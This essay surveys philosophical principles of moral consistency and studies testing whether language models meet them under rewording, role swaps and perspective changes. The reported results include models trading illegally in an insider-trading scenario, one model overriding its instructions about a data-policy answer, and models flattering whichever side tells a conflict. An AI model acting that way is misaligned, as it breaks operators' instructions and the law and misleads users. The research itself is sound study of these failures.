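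**Thick concepts.** Roberts (2018) raises a more troublesome doubt in *Why believe in normative supervenience?* Some moral concepts, such as cruelty and kindness, are *thick*: they seem to describe and evaluate at once. Suppose an act is wrong because it is cruel, and cruel because it gratuitously harms an innocent person. This explanation still contains moral terms, since "gratuitously" means without justification and "innocent" means having done nothing wrong. Roberts argues that nothing in our concepts guarantees that such explanations ever end in purely descriptive facts. If that is right, it is not a conceptual truth that the moral supervenes on the descriptive. The usual reply is that thick properties seem even more firmly tied to the descriptive facts than thin ones like goodness, since it is very hard to believe that two otherwise identical worlds could differ in whether someone acted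 bravely.

Roberts doesn't dispute that the same reasons require the same judgement, so this doubt doesn't affect the test if both texts keep the same thick features. But a tester who replaces "Ana cruelly mocked Ben" with a neutral transcript of what Ana said can't assume that the transcript contains everything that made the mockery cruel. If the verdict changes, it may be because the transcript left out a reason for the original verdict.

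Joseph Raz objects instead that supervenience explains little and doesn't guarantee that we can find anything that explains more, and *The truth in the truth in particularism* (Roberts, 2023) defends his objection. Tristram McPherson answers that supervenience does explain why so many particular cases follow the same pattern. A test can use supervenience without an explanation, as long as the principle is true.

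### From the principle to a test

Showing a model the same text twice and comparing the scores is a worthless test of supervenience. A deterministic model converts the same text into the same activations, so s(x) = w·h(x) is the same both times for every direction w, even a random one. The model's chosen answers can vary between runs, because a model usually samples its words at random and small numerical differences in the computation can change them too. But counting those variations measures the randomness of the model's output, not how it treats like cases.

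The check has content only when the texts differ and the facts don't. Let F(x) be the facts that text x conveys. Every score is trivially a function of x. Supervenience requires it to depend on x only through F(x):

F(x₁) = F(x₂) ⇒ s(x₁) = s(x₂)

*SaGE* (2024) applied the same idea to models' answers, measuring moral consistency across differently worded questions without deciding which answers were right.

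Two texts convey the same facts if every situation that fits one also fits the other. Here is a pair that meets this standard:

1. "On Monday Ana found Ben's wallet in the park and took £40 from it. On Tuesday she spent the £40 on shoes for herself."
2. "On Tuesday Ana spent £40 on shoes for herself. She had taken the £40 on Monday from Ben's wallet, which she had found in the park."

The second text tells the events in reverse order but keeps the people, the place, the days, the sum and the purchase the same. Both texts leave open whether Ana knew whose wallet it was and whether Ben would have minded. Readers fill such gaps with guesses, and a paraphrase that settles either question adds a fact.

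Now suppose that a paraphrase changes only the words "Ana found Ben's wallet in the park and took £40 from it".

| New wording | What changes |
|---|---|
| "Ana went looking for Ben's wallet in the park and took £40 from it" | Intent: she no longer came across the wallet by chance |
| "Ana found Ben's wallet in the park and stole £40 from it" | Blame: Ben can no longer have given her permission |
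| "According to Ben, Ana found his wallet in the park and took £40 from it" | Certainty: she may not have taken anything |

The events look the same at a glance, but in each case a careful judge could reasonably change the verdict.

This complicates the results in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026). Retelling a story from another point of view changed 21 to 27% of verdicts. Wording that pushed towards blame changed 10 to 12%, and wording that pushed towards exoneration 9 to 11%. Some of these changes were probably errors, but a shift in viewpoint can also change how far a reader should trust the account. If Ana says she meant to return the money, we have only her word for it, whereas we normally accept the same claim from an impartial narrator as a fact of the story.

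Careful vetting reduces this problem. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested models on choices such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolour in from the rain first. Evaluators judged separately whether each paraphrase kept the meaning, kept the constraints of the task, read as natural English and really changed the wording. The researchers then inspected 50 paraphrases and found no changes of meaning. On 262 matched prompts, none of four models showed a statistically reliable shift in how often it put the living subject first. However, this overall rate can stay the same even when individual verdicts change, if changes in opposite directions cancel out.

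*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared individual verdicts. Five recent model families gave the same yes-or-no verdict on both wordings in 9 or 10 of 10 pairs, with and without extended reasoning. With only ten pairs, the uncertainty is about 20 percentage points either way.

### Nine models and five wordings

The largest instabilities appear in a study of agents, models that act on someone's behalf. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, start from the fact that people disagree about which values an AI system should follow. Whatever the values, they argue, the system needs a coherent *policy*, a mapping from situations to verdicts that stays the same when nothing relevant changes and responds when something does. By "verdict" they mean the action the system selects. They propose four conditions:

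- *Verdict stability*: rewording a situation doesn't change how often the model chooses an action.
- *Monotonicity*: as the stakes rise along one dimension, the rate moves in one direction or stays put, without going back and forth.
- *Decisiveness*: the model doesn't choose as if by flipping a coin.
- *Pareto viability*: when everyone affected prefers one option and every authority permits it, the model chooses it.

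The first condition is close to supervenience, applied to choices instead of scores. The second goes further by assuming that more of the same consideration never pushes the verdict back the other way, which a particularist might dispute. Libert and colleagues regard only the fourth as a normative commitment.

They wrote three dilemmas in which both options are defensible. In the first, an agent monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak and must decide whether to intervene before the legal review it has been told to wait for. In the second, a support agent must decide whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because of the cost. In the third, a customer of a financial service asks what happens to their data, and the agent must either answer directly or follow its instructions to send a link to the privacy policy.

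Each dilemma had five levels of stakes. The leak, for example, ranged from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. Libert and colleagues wrote five versions of each level, keeping the numbers and all morally relevant features the same, and ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times per model. They also wrote versions in which extra information settled the dilemma one way or the other, and ran each one 20 times, for a total of 10,500 trials per model.

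To compute stability, they measure the variance of the five rates at each level of stakes and subtract the variance that chance alone would produce in 100 runs. They divide the result by 0.30, the largest variance five rates can have, and average over the five levels. Stability is 1 minus the square root of that average, so a score of 1 means that wording made no difference beyond chance. If the rates were 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70% at every level, stability would be about 0.89. If two wordings gave 0% and three gave 100% at one level, and wording made no difference at the other four, it would be about 0.55.

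Monotonicity is the net change from the lowest to the highest stakes divided by the total movement along the way, corrected for chance. If a model recommends the upgrade in 90, 70, 40, 20 and 30% of runs as the price rises, the net change is 60 points and the total movement is 80, which gives 0.75 before the correction. Decisiveness is 1 when every rate is 0 or 100% and 0 when every rate is 50%. Pareto viability is 1 if the model always chooses correctly in the settled cases and 0 if it does no better than chance. The overall competence score is the geometric mean of the four condition scores, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

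| Model | Chemical leak | Data policy | Upgrade | Average | Largest spread between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 points |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 |
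| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 |

No model met all four conditions in all three dilemmas. The last column gives the largest difference between any two wordings at the same level of stakes. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 this was 99 percentage points, so it almost always took the action under one wording and almost never under another. Each figure is a model's worst result out of 15 combinations of dilemma and stakes, so it is a poor guide to typical behaviour. But chance usually shifts a rate based on 100 runs by only about five points, too little to explain gaps this large.

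Models did much better on monotonicity. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and dilemma scored below 0.9, so models mostly responded to rising stakes in a consistent direction, even when wording affected their choices. In the upgrade dilemma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the sale in 96% of runs at the lowest price and 2% at the highest. GPT-5.4 also recommended it less as the price rose, but recommended it more often again at the highest price. Low decisiveness was a more common problem, and in the data-policy dilemma six of the nine models scored below 0.20.

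High competence scores don't always indicate sensitivity to the facts. Several smaller models scored well on the chemical leak by deferring to the engineer at every level of stakes and changing course only when extra information settled the matter. A model can also hold a preference too firmly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was perfectly decisive about answering the customer's data question directly, but it kept doing so after the legal team reported errors in its documents and the customer asked to read the policy online.

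### Hidden policy or no policy?

These results show that wording strongly affects what the models do, but they are weaker evidence that the models judge the same facts differently. Because both options are defensible, a model could judge them equally good under every wording and let the wording break the tie. A habit such as favouring the option mentioned first could produce the spreads in the table. Random tie-breaking wouldn't, because it would give a rate near 50% under every wording. Small influences can also tip the choice more easily when a dilemma is evenly balanced, which may partly explain why *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* found so few reversals.

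The paraphrases are another possible weakness. Libert and colleagues rewrote the scenarios completely, which could easily have implied something new. In an earlier scenario about insider trading, they tested different kinds of change separately. Changing the stock's ticker symbol, the tools' names or the manager's name had weak to moderate effects, while changing the wording and sentence structure had strong ones. One version of Llama 3.3 traded illegally in none of the runs under some company names and in 88.7% under others. Repeating an identical test moved the rates by only 3 to 10 points. Three other models never traded illegally in 27,000 trials, but they may have learned to recognise the scenario, which had already been published.

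Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for the instability, and their data fit both. The first is that the model has a hidden policy, and its choices reflect that policy with errors that depend on the wording. Training the model to respond in the same way to equivalent texts could then bring its behaviour closer to the policy. The second is that the model has no such policy. It predicts the next word from the exact text it is given, and depending on the wording is part of how it decides. In that case, they argue, training on outputs cannot solve the problem in principle, and developers would have to rely on restricting where and how they deploy the model.

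Scores along a goodness direction could provide evidence that choices alone can't. If a model's scores for the two actions stayed the same across five wordings while its choices swung by 90 points, that would suggest the model has a stable assessment but doesn't consistently act on it. If the scores swung with the choices, the direction would fail the supervenience check, though another direction in the same model might still pass.

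## Universalizability: the same verdict when the people are exchanged

Supervenience alone doesn't rule out the view that everybody ought to do whatever Ana wants. If Ana has this authority because she is wise, then anyone equally wise should have it too. If she has it only because she is Ana, it is hard to see that as a moral reason.

Universalizability rules out reasons like "because she is Ana", since being Ana is not a qualitative feature.

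### Hare's principle, Kant's test and impartial concern

Hare (1963) gives the best-known defence of the principle in *Freedom and reason*, starting from ordinary description. Anyone who calls a thing red is committed to calling other things red if they are like it in the relevant way. Similarly, someone who says that Ana ought to return the wallet is committed to saying the same of anyone in a relevantly similar position. The first commitment rests on a rule about the meaning of a word, while the second rests on a moral rule. Hare regards universalizability as a logical thesis and holds that no substantive moral conclusion follows from it alone.

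Universalizability allows the rule behind a verdict to be as detailed as the speaker likes, with any number of exceptions, as long as none of them refers to a particular individual. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* credits Hare with separating two distinctions that had confused Aristotle and Kant. A rule is *universal* if it refers to no individual, and *general* if it covers a wide class of people or acts. "Always give true evidence on oath" is less general than "Always tell the truth", but just as universal.

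Universalizability differs from Kant's test of *maxims*, the principles on which people act. In Kant's test, we ask whether someone could will that everybody act on the maxim. A maxim of making false promises fails because if everyone made them, nobody would believe promises and false ones would be pointless. Universalizability doesn't depend on what would happen if everyone did the same. Suppose Ana goes to the library at noon because it is empty then. If everyone went at noon for that reason, the library would be full, so her plan seems to fail a simple reading of Kant's test. Universalizability implies only that if Ana may go, so may anyone else in her situation, which includes the library being empty.

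Universalizability also doesn't require equal concern for everyone. The principle "Each person should pursue their own interests and ignore everyone else's" is universalizable because it names no individual, but it is incompatible with impartial concern.

### Mackie's three stages

In his 1977 book *Ethics*, the philosopher J. L. Mackie distinguished three stages of universalization, each more demanding than the last. Suppose Ana plays the drums at midnight, and Ben, who lives next door, starts work at five in the morning.

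- *Ignoring who is who.* Ana can't claim a special permission because she is Ana. She must accept that anyone exactly like her, with a neighbour exactly like Ben, may drum at midnight too.
- *Imagining oneself in the other's place.* Ana must also consider whether she would accept the rule if she had Ben's flat and Ben's job. She keeps her own tastes, however, and since she loves drumming and thinks sleep is overrated, she might accept it.
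- *Taking on the other's tastes and ideals.* Ana must consider the rule as someone who loves quiet and perhaps believes that the night is for prayer. She needs a rule that is acceptable from both points of view.

Ignoring who is who is the only purely formal stage. A tester can check it without deciding how much anyone's interests count, whereas the other stages require a view on how to weigh Ana's pleasure against Ben's sleep.

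Hare's own arguments rely on the later stages. In an example recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors imprison their debtors. If B says "I ought to put A into prison", B is committed to a principle under which C should imprison B. Ignoring who is who establishes only that commitment. To get B to withdraw the judgement, Hare also needs B to imagine being in prison and object to it, so the argument fails against a "fanatic" who would willingly go to prison for the principle.

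In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare went further and argued that anyone who makes a moral judgement must give everyone's preferences the same weight as their own. Someone judging Napoleon would have to count Napoleon's wish to win at Waterloo as if it were their own. This leads to a form of utilitarianism, and many readers doubted that merely using moral words could commit anyone to so specific a theory. A label-free check should not depend on that argument, so it should use only the requirement to ignore who is who.

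### Deriving the swap rule

Let C be a complete case involving Ana (a) and Ben (b), and let V(a, C) be the moral verdict on what a does in C.

1. Assume universalizability. Suppose we can pair each individual in one case with an individual in another so that partners have the same qualitative properties and stand in the same relations to the other people in their case. Then partners get the same verdict.
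2. Exchange a and b to make a second case, C′. In C′, a has every qualitative property that b has in C, and b has every one that a has in C. Their relations change places too. If a owes money to b in C, then b owes money to a in C′, and if Clara is a's sister in C, she is b's sister in C′.
3. Pair a in C with b in C′, b in C with a in C′, and everyone else with themselves. Because of how we built C′, partners match in every qualitative respect.
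4. Therefore V(a, C) = V(b, C′) and V(b, C) = V(a, C′).

When two people exchange roles, the verdict on the conduct stays the same but applies to the other person. If Ana wrongs Ben by keeping his money, then after the exchange Ben wrongs Ana by keeping hers. If texts x and x′ describe the two cases and s is the direction's score for how good or bad the conduct is, then s(x) should equal s(x′).

The swap rule adds nothing to supervenience if the base contains only qualitative properties. If the base also includes properties such as being Ana, the two cases differ, because Ana is the finder in one and the owner in the other. Supervenience then allows different verdicts on the two cases, and only universalizability forbids them. The view that everyone ought to do what Ana wants breaks the swap rule, because on this view people would still have to obey Ana if she and Ben exchanged all their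 qualities, including their wisdom and wishes.

### Duties to one's own child, friend or country

The swap rule may seem to conflict with loyalty. Most people think Ana ought to save her own daughter from drowning before a stranger's, even if her daughter is no better a child. Philosophers call such duties *agent-relative* because they refer to the person who has them, as in "each parent ought to protect *their own* child".

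This reference back is harmless, because being someone's parent is a relation anyone could have. "Each parent ought to save their own child first" contains no names. When Ana and Ben exchange places, Ben becomes the parent of the girl who was Ana's daughter, and the duty to save her first passes to him. Likewise, if Ana promised Ben a lift to the hospital, she owes it to him rather than to Clara because she made the promise to him. After the exchange, Ben owes Ana the lift.

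Agent-relative duties affect what a tester should score. Suppose Ana's and Ben's daughters are both drowning and there is time to save only one. Each parent ought to save their own daughter. If "better" means "what one ought to bring about", no single ranking of the two outcomes is right for both parents. The tester can avoid this problem by scoring acts, such as "Ana saves her own daughter", instead of outcomes.

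Loyalty to a country is harder to analyse, because patriots can have different reasons for it. A French soldier who thinks he ought to fight for France because it is his country must accept that a German soldier has the same duty to Germany. If he thinks France deserves his loyalty because of its culture, he must say the same of any country with an equally fine culture. He might reject both reasons and say he would fight for France but not for a perfect replica. The usual reply is that he didn't grow up in the replica and his family never lived there. Those relations are qualitative, since another soldier could have them to another country.

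But if he insists that France would still matter more if every such relation were matched, he does reject universalizability. A defender of the principle can say that this devotion to France is not a moral judgement, but that makes universalizability part of the definition of "moral" and doesn't show that he is mistaken.

### Winch and Captain Vere

Peter Winch argued in 1965 that some moral verdicts bind only the person who reaches them. In his example, from Herman Melville's *Billy Budd*, a ship's master-at-arms falsely accuses Billy, a young sailor, of plotting mutiny. Billy's stammer stops him from answering, and he strikes the man, who dies. Captain Vere believes Billy is innocent before God, but has him hanged because he believes naval law requires it. Winch imagined himself in Vere's position and concluded that he could not have condemned Billy, yet he didn't think Vere had decided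 wrongly. On his view, each man finds out what *he* must do, and neither is committed to saying that others in the same circumstances must do it too.

MacIntyre also denies that moral judgements must be universalizable. He discusses a pupil of Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. When the concept of duty is no help, MacIntyre argues, people make judgements that are not universalizable, and "I ought to stay" may simply announce a decision. Christian Ethics Today's *If It's Right for You Is It Right for Me* raises a similar doubt, but grants that the habit of universalizing helps keep us from making excuses for ourselves.

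One could reply that Winch and Vere would not be in the same case. They differ in character and in what they could bring themselves to do, and these are qualitative differences. Anyone exactly like Vere in these respects ought to do what Vere did. This saves the principle but makes it almost useless for such decisions, because no two people are exactly alike. It would also be strange for Vere to cite his own temperament as a reason to hang someone.

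Another reply is that both courses were permissible, and "I must" expresses a personal resolve. Both courses would then be permissible for anyone in Vere's position. This reply seems more plausible to outside observers than to Vere himself, who thinks he has no choice.

A tester doesn't need to settle the dispute. Winch's argument concerns the verdicts people reach about what they themselves must do. In a third-person story, a tester can exchange everything about two invented characters, including their temperaments and convictions, and Winch gives no reason to think the verdict would then change.

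### Exchanging names, roles and narrators

If a test of the swap rule exchanges *all* of Ana's and Ben's qualitative properties, it also exchanges their names, since being called "Ana" is a property that many people share. The new description is then word for word the same as the old one, so comparing the two scores is useless. A useful test has to exchange everything except their names, which means assuming that what people are called makes no moral difference. That assumption is substantive, though hardly anyone would dispute it.

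Testers can exchange people in several ways, and only some of them test the swap rule.

| Exchange | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Names | "Ana found Ben's wallet and kept the money" becomes "Ben found Ana's wallet and kept the money" | The score stays the same |
| Roles | Ana, who is rich, keeps the money of Ben, who is poor; then Ben, still poor, keeps the money of Ana, still rich | The verdict may change, because the finder is now poor |
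| Narrator | The finder tells the story, and then the owner tells it | The verdict on the finder stays the same, if both give the same facts |

When people exchange roles, some facts about each person stay with that person, so the new case differs from the original. A tester who expects the same verdict must assume that the remaining differences are irrelevant.

Universalizability also doesn't require the same verdict when genders are swapped. Being a woman is a qualitative property, and "wives must obey their husbands" names no individual, so universalizability doesn't exclude it. A tester who changes a husband into a wife and expects the same verdict is assuming that gender is morally irrelevant to the case, which is usually a safe assumption but not a formal requirement.

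The reason "because he is Dutch" refers to a particular country, so universalizability excludes it as a basic reason. But changing the country usually changes qualitative facts too. A Dutch doctor who helps a dying patient end their life may be acting within the law, while a Polish doctor who does the same is breaking it. Someone who thinks the law matters morally could judge the two doctors differently without breaking the swap rule.

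Even a bare name carries such information. In a language model's training text, "Ana" usually goes with female pronouns and often appears in Spanish- or Portuguese-speaking settings. Other names suggest an age, a religion or a social class. When the wallet scenarios C and D differ by 0.2, the finder's apparent gender may be the cause. A tester can reduce this problem by choosing names with similar associations, stating both people's age, sex and nationality, and averaging over many pairs of names. "Person A" and "Person B" suggest less about the people, but the letters have an order, and Oh and Demberg found that just relabelling the options in a dilemma could change models' choices.

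The relations between people are also easy to get wrong. Here is a story with a correct swap and a faulty one. Both adults are women, so their gender stays the same.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Lily and Rose have fallen into a lake. Lily is Ana's daughter and Rose is Mia's. Ana can reach only one girl in time, and she saves Lily. |
| Correct swap | Lily and Rose have fallen into a lake. Lily is Mia's daughter and Rose is Ana's. Mia can reach only one girl in time, and she saves Lily. |
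| Faulty swap | Lily and Rose have fallen into a lake. Lily is Ana's daughter and Rose is Mia's. Mia can reach only one girl in time, and she saves Lily. |

In the original and the correct swap, a mother saves her own daughter. In the faulty swap, the names change in the last sentence but the family relations don't, so Mia saves another woman's child and leaves her own. A different score for this version might well be right. Programs that replace names automatically can easily make this mistake when a text refers to people as "her mother" or "my ex".

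### Changing who tells the story

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Tom van Nuenen and Pratik Sachdeva studied how narration affects models' verdicts. They took 2,939 conflicts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four other models then decided whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault, or gave no verdict. Each model's baseline was its most common verdict in three runs on the original post.

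| Model | Verdicts changed by small edits | Verdicts changed by point of view | Disagreement when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

Small edits, such as adding a remark about the weather, changed verdicts about as often as repeating the question did. Changes in point of view had a much larger effect and tended to produce more verdicts that everyone or no one was at fault. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the models treat the narrator's perspective as morally relevant.

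However, the rewrites don't isolate that perspective. One version turned the narrator into "the main person" in a third-person story. The other kept the first person but removed the forum's jargon and ended with "Am I at fault?" The share of verdicts that changed was only six percentage points lower with this second version, so most of the effect appeared even when the same person told the story.

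The models also received different instructions for each format, and instructions alone can change many verdicts. On 100 unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, and moving the same instructions into the system prompt, where developers specify how a model should behave, changed 22.5%. Two reviewers judged that all 100 rewrites they inspected kept the central conflict, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that a new point of view can subtly change how deliberate an act seems.

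Verdicts changed most often in cases without a clear culprit. Across all 11 rewrites, verdicts that only the other party was at fault changed 8.9% of the time, while verdicts that everyone was at fault changed 50.6% of the time. Overall, 58% of the changes reversed whether the narrator was to blame.

### Hearing both sides

Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, gave models accounts of the same conflict from both sides. They took posts in which the forum's users had sided with the narrator, then used GPT-4o to retell each one from the wrongdoer's side, producing 1,591 pairs. The models could answer only that the narrator was or was not in the wrong.

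The 11 models cleared both narrators in an average of 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama-3-8B. Cheng and colleagues call this *moral sycophancy*, the tendency to take the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

"Ana is not in the wrong" and "Ben is not in the wrong" are about different people, so they contradict each other only if at least one of the two must be in the wrong. That premise comes from the forum's verdict, so the test needs a human label, though only the weak one that somebody is at fault. Asking about the same person both times would remove the need for a label. If a model's answer is that Ben is at fault when Ana tells the story but not when Ben tells it, and both versions give the same facts, at least one answer is wrong.

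The measure also depends on how lenient a model is. A model that blamed every narrator would score zero, even though its verdicts would contradict the forum's premise that only one side is in the wrong. A model that ignored the stories and cleared narrators at random 69% of the time would clear both in about 48% of pairs (0.69 × 0.69 ≈ 0.48) without flattering anyone.

Retelling the stories in the third person removes the user as one of the parties, which helps separate flattery from other explanations. This cut the share of pairs in which GPT-4o emotionally validated both sides from 69% to 29%, but the share in which it cleared both sides fell only from 40% to 35%. The share in which both sides were cleared fell from 68% to 64% for Llama-3-8B and rose from 67% to 68% for Llama-3.3-70B. This suggests that much of the tendency to clear both sides comes from how each story presents its main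 character rather than from flattery.

Inaccurate retellings also weaken the test. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52% of the flipped posts had lost important details. If the wrongdoer's version leaves out the wrong, the model may be right to clear the narrator. Restricting the test to faithful pairs lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but the rate remained substantial, so inaccurate retellings explain only part of the result.

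In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) ran 1,000 of the pairs on newer models, through both developer programming interfaces and public chat applications. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both sides in 82.3% of pairs through the programming interface but only 43% in the application. ChatGPT-5.3's rate was 24.2 points higher in the application. The study doesn't identify the cause, but applications often add their own instructions to the user's text. A test of a goodness direction should therefore use the same surrounding instructions that the model will have in practice.

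*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that when the forum had judged a narrator at fault, models were more likely than average to agree with that verdict if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and more likely to clear the narrator if it mentioned a husband or boyfriend. These posts describe different conflicts, so the pattern may partly reflect what people did rather than their gender. A controlled swap would keep the conflict fixed and change only the gendered words.

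### Changing the judge

*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) varied the judge and kept the parties the same. The researchers chose 131 disputes about relationships on which people were evenly divided, and told four models to judge them as one of 500 characters, who varied in age, gender, country, social class, politics and personality. The models rated blame on a scale from 1 (the author of the post is to blame) to 5 (the other party is to blame), and the average human rating was 3.

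Politics and personality made the most difference. Characters on the libertarian left blamed the author least, and those on the authoritarian right most. Male characters blamed the author more than female or non-binary ones, while social class had no statistically significant effect. With three of the four models, every group of characters leaned towards blaming the author. GPT-4o also leaned that way without a character, with an average rating of 2.86.

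Universalizability concerns one judge's verdicts on matching cases, so these differences between characters don't violate it. They also don't support Winch, because the characters are judging someone else's conduct rather than deciding what they must do. A model told to answer as an authoritarian may be accurately predicting what an authoritarian would say. To test a goodness direction, it would be more informative to measure how it scores a fixed story under different characters. If the score changed with the character's politics, the direction would be tracking what that character approves of.

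## Is "better than" transitive?

The transitivity check compares cases that differ, while the supervenience and universalizability checks compare verdicts on matching cases. Transitivity is also the most disputed of the three principles. It concerns "better than, all things considered", which takes every relevant respect into account.

### Betterness, preference and choice

A person's preferences can form a cycle even if the relation "better than" never does. The person may be confused, or may weigh the same facts differently from one comparison to the next.

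What we ought to choose can also differ from what is better. Suppose doctors could cure one young person of a fatal illness, save 10,000 people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion from a very slight one. Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, considers a view on which, when choosing between any two of these, they should help the 10,000 rather than the one, the billions rather than the 10,000, but the one rather than the billions. A possible reason to save the one, even if the other outcome is better, is that letting someone die to spare others a very slight impairment would disrespect that person. "Ought to be chosen over" would then form a cycle while "better than" did not, so asking a model which rescue doctors should choose doesn't test the same relation as asking which outcome is better.

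A tester also needs to distinguish cycles from gaps in a ranking.

| Pattern | A and B | B and C | A and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive ranking | A is better | B is better | A is better |
| Cycle | A is better | B is better | C is better |
| Failure without a cycle | A is better | B is better | Neither is better |
| Incomplete ranking | A is better | Neither is better | Neither is better |

A ranking is incomplete if some pairs are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither option is better and they are not equally good. Careers in medicine and music may be incommensurable. If they were equally good, a slightly higher salary for the musician would make music the better career, but it doesn't seem to.

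The incomplete ranking in the table doesn't violate transitivity, which applies only when A is better than B and B is better than C. But a model that has to pick a winner from every pair might pick A over B, B over C and C over A, a cycle that its ranking doesn't contain. A tester can reduce this problem by allowing "neither" as an answer.

### The case for transitivity

John Broome holds that transitivity is part of the meaning of comparatives, including "better than". If Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Clara, anyone who denies that Ana is taller than Clara has misunderstood "taller".

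Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, grants that people can use "better" like this. But in another sense, A is better than B if, from an impartial perspective, there is most reason to rank A above B, given everything relevant to comparing those two. Temkin argues that whether this relation is transitive depends on the structure of value, not on a definition.

Kraut, in a review of Temkin's 2012 book *Rethinking the Good*, supports this with a league of three baseball teams. The first always beats the second through pitching, the second always beats the third through batting, and the third always beats the first through strategy. If the better of two teams is the one that always wins, "better team" forms a cycle. The example casts doubt on the idea that grammar alone guarantees transitivity, though someone could reply that "better team" doesn't mean "team that wins this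 match-up".

People often take transitivity for granted in everyday reasoning. In one of Temkin's examples, a buyer chooses among seven cars by comparing two at a time and discarding the loser. This takes six comparisons instead of the 21 needed to compare every pair. If "better than" could form cycles, a car discarded early might be better than the winner.

The *money-pump* argument aims to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. Suppose Ana prefers a holiday in Rome to one in Oslo, Oslo to Lima, and Lima to Rome. She has a ticket to Rome. She pays £10 to exchange it for Lima, another £10 to exchange Lima for Oslo, and another £10 to exchange Oslo for Rome. She now has the ticket she started with and £30 less.

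Temkin and Stuart Rachels, the other leading critic of transitivity, reply that a sensible person would see the problem and stop trading. Handfield (2014), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, objects that this leaves Ana without a way to choose. If each option is worse than some other, none is best, and a rule such as "choose something that nothing else beats" gives her no guidance. If one of the options is torture, the rule gives her no reason to avoid it. Voorhoeve doubts that money pumps show irrationality, but thinks transitivity is compelling because we need to avoid such dead ends. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* argues instead that there are several ways to choose from such a series, and that none depends on whether betterness is transitive.

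These arguments show only that acting on cyclic judgements could leave us worse off, or that such judgements may fail to guide us. To conclude that value itself has no cycles, we would also have to assume that the facts about value can always guide choice. Kraut accepts that cycles would be painful to live with, but doesn't think this makes them impossible.

### The spectrum argument

Rachels devised the first *spectrum argument* against transitivity in 1993. Nebel's *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (2018) gives a version with 26 lives, each neutral except for one long pain.

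| Life | Pain | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A | Excruciating agony | 1 year |
| B | Slightly less intense than A | 2 years |
| C | Slightly less intense than B | 4 years |
| D | Slightly less intense than C | 8 years |
| … | … | … |
| Y | Mild | About 16.8 million years |
| Z | Slightly milder than Y, like a hangnail | About 33.6 million years |

Pummer (2017), in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, states the premises precisely:

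- *Finite Spectrum*: A finite number of slight steps leads from the intensity of torture to that of a hangnail.
- *Tradeoffs*: If one pain is only slightly milder than another, it is worse overall if it lasts long enough.
- *No Hangnails for Torture*: No length of time with a hangnail is worse than two years of torture.

By Tradeoffs, B is worse than A, C is worse than B, and so on to Z. (If doubling the duration isn't enough at some step, we can multiply it by five or 100.) Transitivity then implies that Z is worse than A. But most people find it absurd that any length of time with a hangnail could be worse than a long period of agony. If they are right about this and about every step, then Z is better than A even though each step from A to Z makes things worse.

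Temkin has informally polled lecture audiences, thousands of people in all, on similar questions, and estimates that over 95% give the answers that lead to the cycle. For the version about benefits to different people, Voorhoeve cites a study in which only a minority accepted both kinds of judgement.

Temkin no longer claims that transitivity is false. He thinks the argument proves that we must give up at least one very plausible claim, and compares himself to a juggler who has to drop a ball but can't bear to lose any of them.

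### Does value depend on the alternatives?

Temkin traces the problem to a conflict between two views of value. On the *Internal Aspects View*, an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features. We could then in principle give each outcome a number and rank them all, which would make betterness transitive.

On the *Essentially Comparative View*, which factors matter, and how much, can depend on which alternatives are being compared. When we compare A with B, it seems right to multiply intensity by duration. When we compare A with Z, most people don't, because agony, unlike a hangnail, devastates a life. If each method is right for its own comparison, the rankings form a cycle.

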